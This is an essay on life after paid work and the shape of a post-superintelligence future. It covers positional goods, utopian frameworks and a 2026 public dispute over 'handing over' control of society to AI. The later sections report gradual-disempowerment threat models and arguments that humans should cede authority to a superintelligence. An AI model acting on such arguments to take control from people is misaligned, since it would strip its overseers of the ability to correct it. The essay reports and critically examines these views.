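An American study with much larger prizes is more relevant. Its winners got an average of $7.2 million in today's money, and those who kept working got an average of $5.2 million. If 85 per cent kept working, the rest must have won over $18 million on average. People who win several million dollars often keep their jobs, but those who win the most seem more likely to leave. Even the winners who left had friends who still had to work.

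### Living on someone else's money

Citizens of the Gulf states have come closer than most people to receiving an income from national wealth. In 2001, most of these states employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. Ebshoy Mikhaeil and Adam Okulicz-Kozaryn reported in 2025 that public employees in Arab countries were happier and more satisfied than private employees. Public jobs were secure and well paid, with light duties, and many young people preferred to stay unemployed until they could get one. Chan and colleagues do not give the size of the difference, and it is hard to know how much of it came from the pay. These citizens also had jobs, so we can learn more from them about undemanding work than about having no work.

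The arrangement depended on the price of oil. When the price crashed in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies and often answered protests by restricting people's freedom to organise and speak out.

People who depend on a husband or wife run a similar risk, though they may be content until the marriage breaks down. Liana Sayer and colleagues found in 2011 that having a job made it easier for women to leave unhappy marriages but did not make satisfied wives more likely to leave. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent, largely because more women gave up paid work to raise children.

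If machines did all the work, almost everyone would depend on whoever controlled them. Marta could be as satisfied as a retired German and still have no way to object if her income stopped. The price of oil would no longer matter, but a surplus of goods would not by itself give her a say in who received them.

### Do people need jobs?

Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a 2025 poll in which Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Sixty-seven per cent said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Even among young people, under 30 per cent welcomed the chance to pursue their own interests instead.

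A later Blue Rose report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), found that 54 per cent of respondents wanted the government to make sure people who lost jobs to AI got new ones, while 17 per cent preferred direct payments. Blue Rose works for Democrats, and *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, called the report a party messaging document. But a majority of Trump voters also chose jobs, so party loyalty probably doesn't explain the result.

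The retired Americans who are satisfied with their lives seem to contradict the 67 per cent. This may be partly because people who hear "a world without paid work" imagine being laid off, which is bad for people, rather than their parents' retirement. They may also be judging something other than satisfaction. A retired man can enjoy his days and still feel that he matters less than he used to, as the small average loss of purpose suggests.

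He also has forty years of work behind him. Many people regard retirement as a reward earned by working, which is part of why nobody blames him for spending Tuesday fishing. His example shows that people can be happy after they stop working, but not whether they would be happy if they had never started.

### How far the evidence reaches

A world without jobs would remove both the shame of not having one and the satisfaction of having earned a rest. Nobody in these studies had lost both. People who inherit enough never to need a job would be a closer comparison, as would aristocrats, although aristocratic life often revolved around rank. Chan and colleagues covered neither group, and suggest studying people who save hard so they can retire in their thirties or forties.

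The people in the studies also expected to die within a few decades. The longest gap between a Swedish lottery draw and the survey was 22 years, whereas Marta might live for thousands of years without ageing. Studies of pensioners therefore can't show whether people would run out of things to do after a thousand years.

The people in these studies also had ordinary human minds. In a plastic world, engineers might prevent the decline in thinking that follows early retirement, or remove the wish for a job. The studies can show what would need fixing for people as they are, but not whether the wish for a job is worth keeping.

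The greatest difference is that nearly all of these people could still be useful to somebody. Retired volunteers benefit more when they feel that others appreciate their help. Grandparents who occasionally look after a grandchild tend to have better mental health, although those who bring one up often find it a strain. If Marta retired tomorrow, she could do the accounts for a local charity that would otherwise struggle to do them. Under deep redundancy, the charity would have better accounts without her, and it might not need to exist.

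People would also lose the option of doing useful work. Today a retired woman who misses work can usually find something that needs doing, even if it's unpaid. In a post-instrumental world, she could choose among any number of games and hobbies, but nobody would need her work. If being forced out of useful work is what harms people, everyone in that world would face that harm.

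## What would still be scarce?

With no accounts to keep, Marta has time for the hill race that her running club holds every spring. Machines can give all ten runners better shoes, stronger hearts and perfect coaching, so that everyone finishes five minutes sooner, but still only one of them can come first.

First place is a positional good, meaning its worth depends on others having less of it. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post about Bostrom's book, lists positional goods as an exception to the idea that people in a plastic, or malleable, world could have anything they wanted. The term comes from the economist Fred Hirsch, who argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* (1976) that no amount of economic growth can satisfy the desires for distinction, exclusive access and leadership.

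Hirsch used the term "positional good" for more than rank. According to Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025), he meant any scarce good whose supply people can hardly increase without spoiling it, such as old master paintings, beautiful landscapes and top jobs. Ten people who don't care about rank may still compete for one house by the sea because they all like the sea.

The American economist Robert Frank uses the term more narrowly, for goods that people judge largely by comparison. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he reports that most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. They care more about rank in houses than in holidays, so they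 give up free time to compete over houses. If houses cost nothing, everyone could have 6,000 square feet, but people who wanted the biggest house would ask for more.

Frank compares this to an arms race. Suppose winning the hill race is worth 20 points to each runner, and each loses 1 point by training. If nobody trains, Marta has one chance in ten of winning, which is worth 2 points. If only she trains, her chance rises to one in two. If everyone else trains and she doesn't, she has no chance.

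| | Marta doesn't train | Marta trains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else trains | 2 | 9 |
| Everybody else trains | 0 | 1 |

Marta does better if she trains, no matter what the others do, and the same is true for each of them. So they all train, and each ends up with 1 instead of 2. Xiao (2024) quotes Hirsch's version: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better."

People with nothing else to strive for might enjoy the training, which would make it a benefit rather than a burden. The race would then be worth running even for whoever came last. But if all ten runners wanted to win, nine would still not get what they wanted.

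### What machines cannot make more of

Another person's attention is scarce in much the same way as rank. If everyone attends to one person at a time, the average audience is one. When ten thousand people listen to Marta sing, nearly all of them have nobody listening to them. Love is even harder to guarantee, because the man Marta loves may love somebody else. In a plastic world an engineer could make him love her, but she probably wants him to love her without being edited.

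Machines could hang a perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* in every house, but Leonardo painted only one. If eight billion people each lived 5,775 years and took turns alone with the original, each would get about 23 seconds. Sharing places is also difficult because visitors change them. Hirsch's example is the undiscovered tourist destination, which is no longer undiscovered once enough people have found it, even if it is as beautiful as before.

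Authority over shared decisions cannot grow either. Suppose Marta wants her valley kept dark at night so she can see the stars, but her neighbours want it lit. They can vote, or one of them can decide, but they cannot each have the final say. Hirsch thought people enjoyed leadership less when they had to share it. Moving to separate valleys, or separate virtual worlds, would settle many such quarrels, but people would still have to agree on how to divide the land or computing power.

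### Wants that keep growing

Ordinary goods would be almost free in a post-scarcity future, but someone might want a whole galaxy. In the lottery surveys, most people named a sum that would be enough, though a minority wanted as much as they could get. A few people with unlimited wants could use up whatever everyone else left.

The supply of matter is limited. Because the universe keeps expanding, anyone leaving today could never get farther than about 16.6 billion light years, even at the speed of light, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). The expansion also carries groups of galaxies out of one another's reach. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) concludes that a civilisation will eventually lose most of the matter it could have colonised, although it might save some by gathering it first. People with unlimited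 wants would therefore have a reason to gather matter quickly, which would make sharing harder.

How badly people would clash depends on what they want. *Convergence and Compromise*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, describes a scenario in which one group wants a pleasant, familiar utopia and another wants as much wellbeing as possible. The first could take the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy within reach. If there were a hundred galaxies to divide, the first group would get all it wanted and the second would get 99 per cent. But if both groups wanted as many galaxies as possible for different purposes, any galaxy one group gained would be lost to the other, and an even split would leave each with half.

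They can do better if they also want something in common. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who would each spend everything on simulations of themselves, but who also care a little about something they all value, called "consensium". Suppose there are a million of them with one unit of resources each. A unit spent on simulations is worth 1,000 to its owner, while a unit spent on consensium is worth 1 to every person. If they each spend their unit on simulations, each gets 1,000, but if they all agree to spend it on consensium, each gets 1,000,000.

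Each of them would gain a further 999 by breaking the agreement while the others kept it, so they would need unbreakable contracts, which Forethought thinks superintelligence could provide. But Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that binding commitments also make threats possible, since one group could commit to producing something another group hates unless the other group pays. And some people have no consensium to agree on. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods, so nothing they could build would serve both.

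### Other people as the last scarce good

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, gives a more hopeful answer. He points to Starbucks, which replaced workers with machines, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas for each shop. He expects people to spend a growing share of their income in what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a human's involvement. His examples include nurses, teachers, therapists and live performers. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this sector will stay scarce because humans are "naturally scarce".

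Imas's historical model is farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things. If AI makes manufactured goods cheap, Imas expects people to spend the savings on work done by other people.

Some of his evidence comes from experiments. He and Kristóf Madarász found that buyers would pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that other people, chosen at random, couldn't get it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't paying to show off. In his later work with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a print made by a human, but only 21 per cent to one made with AI.

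These experiments suggest that some of the wants Imas puts in the relational sector could not be met for everybody. A buyer who wants a print because others can't have it needs those others to go without. By contrast, a patient who wants a kind nurse loses nothing when the patient in the next bed has one too, and people could in principle provide enough kindness for everyone.

Philip Trammell, who calls such goods "human-intrinsic" in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, doubts even the forecast about spending. Replying to Imas, he pointed out that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost none of their income on human performers. He thinks this is mostly because inventors kept giving them new things to buy, and AI would speed up invention. Imas claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies, not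 that workers' share of income will rise. He also allows that land, energy and computing power may stay scarce.

### Life at court

In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier accepts that relationships may be what is left when machines do everything else, and she dreads the prospect. Her examples come from royal courts, where people's standing depended on whom they knew. The duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV, had every comfort. By her account, he spent most of his life in disputes over things like which families could use a heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there. Catherine the Great was far more open-minded than Saint-Simon, but her memoirs describe much the same life in St Petersburg, with no privacy and constant talk about who might have offended Empress Elizabeth.

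Collier finds milder, more recent versions. In 1984 the sociologist Susan Ostrander described upper-class women in a Midwestern city who had never expected to need jobs. They raised money for the opera and hospitals, though about a third disliked doing it and few cared much whether it achieved anything. One said she got her satisfaction from "that illusion of being useful". In Boston's West End in the 1950s, Herbert Gans found working-class Italian Americans who cared little about their jobs and spent almost all their free time with relatives and childhood friends. Their life was warm and close, but boys might bully another boy who did too well at school.

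Collier's explanation is that people whose dignity depends on belonging to a group will police who belongs and how members behave. Through work, people can also earn respect for their skill and effort, including from those who aren't friends or family.

The court at Versailles is Collier's most vivid case but probably not her best. Courtiers competed for the favour of one ruler, who could give them land and income, and abundance would make such gifts less important. Collier says that Versailles grew out of centuries of feudal custom and that a world without work need not become like it. Gans thought the West Enders' distrust of outsiders was largely a sensible response to being poor. Ostrander's women are closer to Marta's position because they lacked nothing, and Collier calls their life small but not bad. However, if a few people controlled the machines, everyone else might have to compete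 for their favour as the courtiers did for the ruler's.

Adam Smith, whom Collier also cites, thought that friendship became freer once people no longer needed allies to survive, which seems to favour abundance. Collier replies that people can depend on their friends for an identity as well as for a living, and that Ostrander's women did.

### Many ladders and small ponds

One remedy is to have more contests. In *Class, Flatus, Parties*, Farrell (2006) quotes the writer Will Wilkinson, who argues that only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of any ranking, but the number of rankings is unlimited. If Marta's club added nine more events, all ten members could be first at something. *Polycentric status contests* (2026) supports Wilkinson with an economic model in which markets tend to break up the most damaging status contests into competing hierarchies, while governments often prop up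 a single hierarchy.

Farrell answers that people rank the rankings themselves. An office worker whom everyone looks down on may be a top-level elf in an online game, but he knows that strangers in a bar will not be impressed. A mathematician replied under Farrell's post that outsiders consider his profession half crazy, while its members consider themselves the best of the best. Extra rankings can therefore satisfy someone who wants to excel among people who care about the same thing, but someone who wants the whole world's admiration would have to replace that want with a smaller one. Each ranking also needs enough participants. Another reader, who played the board game Go, said that American clubs struggled to find enough players for even matches. In the same discussion, the philosopher Chris Bertram pointed out that extra rankings do nothing for a person who wants the house by the sea.

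The smaller communities that Yudkowsky favours work by limiting whom people compare themselves with. A reply to Farrell from the Cato Institute gives the example of a champion high-school quarterback in a Texas town that loves football. He feels on top of the world, and it doesn't bother him that a famous professional is better, because the two are never in the same room. Frank also concludes that local rank matters most, but this means that a small community would leave people's comparisons with those closest to them in place. He cites a study in which women whose sisters' husbands earned more than their own were 16 to 25 per cent more likely to look for paid work. A small community can satisfy the quarterback's want, but he has to stay in a small town, and his teammates still rank below him.

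### Machine rivals and edited desires

Artificial companions could take the losing places. Marta could race nine lifelike machines that always finished just behind her, then sing to ten thousand more. If the machines aren't conscious, she gets the experience of winning and performing, but she has beaten nobody and nobody is listening. The lower value that bidders placed on exclusive AI prints suggests the difference would matter to many people. If the machines are conscious, they are new people with wants of their own, and someone has created nine of them to lose a race. People who wanted love from made-to-order partners would face the same choice.

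Engineers could instead remove the wish to be first. Melting Asphalt's *The Economics of Social Status* suggests they might not need to. It treats status mainly as a means to other things, such as money and sex, and says nobody would play status games in heaven, where souls lack nothing. If so, much of the competition would fade once people had everything else. *Are there social limits to growth?* likewise finds no reason in principle to expect more status-seeking in richer societies. But Imas's anonymous buyers still wanted what others couldn't have, even though they had no status to gain.

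Editing people's desires changes what they want, and it doesn't end all competition. Frank argues that even a complete cure for envy would leave people competing, because many rewards depend on relative position. In his example, families must keep up with their neighbours' spending on housing or send their children to worse schools. Abundance could make every school good, but people who love the sea would still want the same seaside houses.

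A neater arrangement is for nine runners to give up wanting to win while Marta keeps the wish. Everyone then gets what they want, if somebody can decide fairly who keeps it. But Marta might be disappointed. In Imas and Madarász's theory, people want a thing more when others want it and can't have it, so she may care less about first place once nobody else wants it.

### Ten wishes for one race

These conflicts are a problem for value specification even if everyone knows exactly what they want. Suppose each of the ten runners writes "I want to win the race". All ten are sincere and well informed, and they have thought about it for years. Anyone who collects their answers has a correct list of wants but still doesn't know what should happen.

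A plan needs a rule for choosing between them, and the right rule depends on why people want the thing. A lottery would be a reasonable way to allocate the house by the sea, because the winner could enjoy the view just as much, but it would be no use for allocating first place in a race, because the winner wanted to beat the other runners. Trade also works for some scarce things and not others. Forethought describes a millionaire who buys nearly every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait from people who are happy to sell. Marta could pay nine people to slow down, but she would then cross the line first without having beaten anyone.

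Yudkowsky's proposal would have the machine leave matters open where people's wishes diverge. Leaving open who gets the house would also amount to a rule, since whoever gets there first will probably keep it. Somebody has to choose among lotteries, turns, contests, markets and votes, and the ten runners may disagree about which to use. Authority over a shared decision would still be scarce, because they can't each have the final say.

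## Must the answer be settled in advance?

Some philosophers think people should set up conditions from which good futures can develop, rather than specify the ideal future now. In the same way, runners who can't agree on a rule could form separate clubs without working out which was best. One club might race, another might run without keeping times, and a third might let its members redesign their hearts.

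### A framework for utopias

Robert Nozick, who invented the experience machine, defended this idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He listed several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thought not, so he proposed many communities that people could found, join or leave, but that could not force their way of life on each other. A monastery could forbid talking and a commune could forbid private property, as long as members could leave.

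His best argument is that someone who designs a society from scratch has to get everything right beforehand, while people who can try out many societies only have to notice when they would rather live elsewhere. If nobody can predict what Marta would want in a world without limits, she could find out by moving, and she could judge each place by her everyday life there. Abundance would help, because she could leave without worrying about rent or a job.

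Children can't use the framework in this way. A six-year-old hasn't chosen her community and can't move out of it. Nozick recognised that children would somehow have to learn about other communities, and that some parents would think it vital to prevent this. The American Supreme Court faced a similar conflict in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children in the case had testified about what she wanted.

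Most children raised Amish later join the church. They may like the life, or they may feel unprepared for any other. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that in many traditional groups, girls have the most reason to leave and the least chance of doing so, because they get less schooling and marry young. In a post-scarcity world, a girl wouldn't need qualifications to leave, but she still couldn't ask for another way of life if she had never heard of one. A rule that every child must visit other communities would help her, but it would also overrule parents who value innocence more than choice.

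In a plastic world, a community could design its children to love the life it offered, rather than keep them ignorant, and could edit any adults who joined. Suppose two villages have 1,000 people each. The first is a better place to live, but every year 2% of its residents move to the second out of curiosity. The second edits newcomers so that they never want to leave. Ignoring births and deaths, after a hundred years the better village has 133 people and the other has 1,867. Nozick expected people to abandon bad communities, but in this case the worse village keeps growing, and everyone in it would sincerely say they were happy to stay.

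The framework could forbid communities from editing anyone's willingness to leave, or require them to restore residents' old desires for a week every few years. Neither rule would do much for someone whose makers had designed her to love the village from birth, because she would have no old desires to return to.

### What free exit costs

Even among adults with unedited minds, a right to leave can destroy something that nearly everyone wants. In a hypothetical village of a hundred families who value living together, life is worth one point to each family for every ten families who stay, so it is worth 10 if everyone stays. Ten families have an offer elsewhere worth 10.5, another ten have one worth 9.5, and so on, down to 1.5 for the last ten.

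The ten families with the best offers leave, and each gains half a point. Life in the village is now worth only 9 points, so the families with offers of 9.5 leave too. This continues until nobody is left. The families end up with 600 points between them, instead of the 1,000 they would have had if everyone had stayed. Ninety of the hundred families are worse off, although each made a sensible choice.

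The families could prevent this by signing a contract to stay, but then a family that came to hate the village would be trapped. Anyone who insists on free exit puts the freedom to leave above a way of life that works only if people stay. People who think everyone should worship the same God also can't get the world they want under Nozick's framework. He called those who would force everyone into one pattern "imperialistic" utopians, and accepted that his framework excluded them.

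Many people would agree with him. Karnofsky's respondents most liked the utopia that let people do as they pleased. But putting freedom above shared worship or a lasting village partly answers the question of what people value, which the framework was supposed to leave open.

### On the way to somewhere good

The philosopher William MacAskill offers a more general version of the idea in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*. He calls it "viatopia", from the Latin for "way", and defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". Nozick's framework could be one kind of viatopia. MacAskill proposes a similar scheme and expects free choice to let the best societies prevail over time, but the example of the village that edits its newcomers makes that doubtful.

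MacAskill rejects two other approaches. One is to work out the ideal society and aim for it. People in every generation have been confident that they knew what that society was, but many of their utopias, starting with Plato's *Republic*, now look dreadful. He expects our descendants to feel the same about ours. The other, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", is to fix the most urgent problem and then the next. MacAskill thinks this would fail when superintelligence brought many huge problems at once. People would have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser and safer first, and they couldn't do that without some idea of the future they were aiming for.

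He thinks people can recognise a good stopping place without knowing their final destination. A teenager with no idea what she wants to do can still see that an education will keep her options open. Adventurers lost in the wilderness should head for high ground, where they can look around.

He gives a more exact definition in a footnote. His benchmark is an outcome so good that, judging from today, a better one has only a one in ten thousand chance. A society is a viatopia if its prospects are worth at least half as much as a guarantee of that outcome. If the benchmark is worth 100, a society certain to get a future worth 45 doesn't qualify. A society with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 90 and a 40 per cent chance of a worthless one does, because its expected value is 54.

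Many people would prefer the certain 45. For those who don't think such values can be measured and averaged, MacAskill offers another definition: a viatopia must have a very high chance of leading to a near-best future and a very low chance of leading to an extremely bad one. The gamble would not meet this definition. So two people who both want a viatopia could disagree about which of these societies is one.

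His provisional list of conditions begins with things that would help a society whatever its aims: material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and very little risk of catastrophe. He models these on the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", the things rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction well. People should keep many futures possible and be able and willing to reflect on their values. They should also organise debate so that better arguments win, make decisions in ways that help people get what they value, and make these arrangements hard to overturn.

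In 1973, Thomas Nagel argued against Rawls that primary goods are not equally useful for every way of life. They suit people with individual plans better than people who need a particular kind of society to live well. The same is true of MacAskill's list. An Amish farmer may think that material abundance would ruin his community, and a believer may not want every generation to reopen the question of God.

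Keeping futures open also conflicts with keeping the arrangements stable. If nobody can overturn a viatopia, a future without one is no longer possible. One of MacAskill's readers welcomed this and suggested society should never settle on a final destination, because what looked like a grand vision might turn out to be a narrow dead end. That would suit people who love exploring better than those who want to reach a destination.

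### Why describe a destination at all?

To tell whether a society is on track for a near-best future, people need some idea of which futures are good. Similarly, whoever decided that MacAskill's teenager should study mathematics relied on a rough idea of what adults do. A planner who refused to picture the future could not judge whether Nozick's communities were turning out well. She could only count how many people stayed, and that measure would favour the village that edits its residents.

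People without a picture of the future they want may also accept whatever comes first. MacAskill himself warns that without a positive vision, markets and rivalry between countries will decide the outcome, and he sees little reason to expect a good one. Karl Marx refused to write what he called recipes for the cookshops of the future. When the Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917, they had little guidance on how to run a socialist economy. They seized grain from peasants, then in 1921 let peasants sell it again. A detailed plan might have been no better, and they were also fighting a civil war, but people elsewhere had no description to compare with the result.

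Another reason, according to Karnofsky, is that anyone deciding how much effort to put into protecting humanity's future should consider how good it could be. He found that hardly anyone discussed this.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo tried to describe an ideal future in *Characterising utopia* (2020). He complains that technology enthusiasts picture happier, cleverer and longer-lived individuals but forget relationships, which most people say matter most to them. Utopian novels such as *Walden Two* redesign society but usually ignore what technology could do. He therefore covers individual lives, relationships and humanity as a whole.

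Some of his suggestions concern things people now have too little time for. Friends could part for centuries knowing they would meet again. Someone could watch her grandchildren's families branch out into a "forest of descendants", or spend several hundred years on one project. Lives might come in phases, and a person who had got what she wanted from one phase could move on to another that would have made no sense to her before. He also imagines entirely new emotions. He says that our ability to enjoy music is an accident of evolution, and that engineers could deliberately give people other pleasures just as rich.

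Ngo worried that his essay was naive because its suggestions don't add up to one story. He decided this was an advantage, since a grand story is more seductive and more likely to miss the point completely. Separate suggestions also avoid some of the top-down feel that puts people off descriptions of utopias. But a list leaves out how its items affect one another, and Ngo admits he doesn't know how to stop people with more free time from using it to compete for status.

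The most useful part for a planner may be his list of changes he thinks could be good in either direction. He can imagine a utopia with almost no secrets and one with complete privacy. He is unsure whether people should stay separate individuals or merge into larger minds, how far they should design their children, and whether humanity should let its values drift. A framework would most need to keep these futures open, and nobody could know that without first describing them.

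Describing possible futures also reveals conflicts that are easy to miss in a general promise to keep the future open. Suppose Marta moves to a village with no secrets, while her son stays in one where privacy is sacred. Everything he has told her is now public. Each village's rules work on their own, but the villages can't both keep them if Marta and her son talk to each other.

### Choices that nobody can take back

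A framework keeps options open only while people can still change course, and some early choices would prevent that. A ruler could use AI to take permanent control, for example. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose control without anyone seizing power. In their account, economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As machines become cheaper and better at each task, anyone who keeps using humans falls behind those who don't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. Companies that grow rich from AI can then spend their money influencing laws and public opinion in favour of more AI.

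They think humans could permanently lose influence through a series of steps that each look sensible, without anyone choosing that result. Their argument assumes that people wouldn't agree to stop in time. People have sometimes agreed to give up useful things, such as the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but cheap substitutes made that easier. A country that refused cheap machine labour might give up a great deal.

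MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection" for this reason. People would first make the world stable and safe from catastrophe, and then debate what the best society would be before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies or redesigning the human mind. People would do the thinking themselves, whereas Yudkowsky proposed having a machine predict what they would want if they were better informed. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as only one possible viatopia. He also thinks it might take little calendar time, because superintelligence could do a lot of thinking quickly.

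Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection would need something like a world government to stop anyone from going ahead. Such a government would be hard to get rid of. Waiting could also do irreversible harm. About 60 million people die every year, and if the reflection delayed a cure for ageing, people would die whom the cure could have saved. But a cure would also change the debate, since people who hold today's opinions would still be alive to vote in a thousand years.

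Another of MacAskill's readers asked whether a well-meaning superintelligence would be far better than humans at answering these questions. If so, people might ask it to decide as well as advise.

### The quarrel over handing over

That suggestion became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described a view she had often heard in San Francisco, that the best realistic outcome is for people to live comfortably under a benevolent AI that decides where civilisation goes. She doubted that "democracy" would mean much in such a world, and asked when most of humanity had agreed to it. She quoted Scott Alexander's argument for the view, which was that if people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it shared their values, he would rather let it choose humanity's direction.

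Two weeks later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over authority to giving up driving once driverless cars are safer. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they decided less well.

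Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek).

On the day of the Axios report, Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender human free will "absurd". He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also reports his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control without making different products. Microsoft's Mustafa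 Suleyman agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its report, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

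None of these executives publicly defends letting AI govern, so they disagree mainly about one another's sincerity and about what keeping control would require. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's own writing, and clearer statements by others at Anthropic, contradict his disavowal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the disavowal consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but thinks no AI company has a workable alternative to handover. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligence.

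Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, says many people in the industry accept a handover to AI without thinking it good. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he told an audience at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). If he is right, their acceptance is very little evidence of what they want, because it is based on what they expect.

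### Is steering something people want?

The dispute depends partly on whether control over the future is valuable in itself or only as a means to good results. If Marta wants people to stay in charge only because she doesn't trust machines to govern well, then proof that a machine would govern better should change her mind. If she also values people governing themselves, she could accept the proof and still want people in charge. Suppose life in her town would be worth 100 if a machine ran it and 90 if the residents did. She should prefer the residents if self-government is worth more than 10 to her. Amodei's remark about staying in charge even when people decide less well makes sense only if control is worth something apart from its results.

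In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) reports that respondents to a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 Americans did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. They may value self-government, or they may not believe that an AI would treat them well, and opinion polls can't easily separate these two reasons.

In an experiment with small sums, reported in 2014, David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let people bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. People often chose their own even when they thought the partner was more likely to be right. On average, they gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings to keep control. This suggests that people value control for itself, though some may just have enjoyed betting on themselves.

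But someone who bets on her own answer controls the whole bet, while Marta would have only one vote in eight billion on humanity's future. If a machine took over that decision, she would personally lose almost nothing. She might still want humans to decide, just as people care about their country's independence without expecting to run it. If she wants to steer her own life, she could lose much more to a machine that arranged her days than to one that set interest rates.

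Nozick's small communities would give Marta a larger share in decisions, and some could experiment with handing control to a machine. She could spend a year in a village where the machine decided everything, and go home if she disliked it. If all of humanity handed over control and kept no way to take it back, she would have nowhere else to go.
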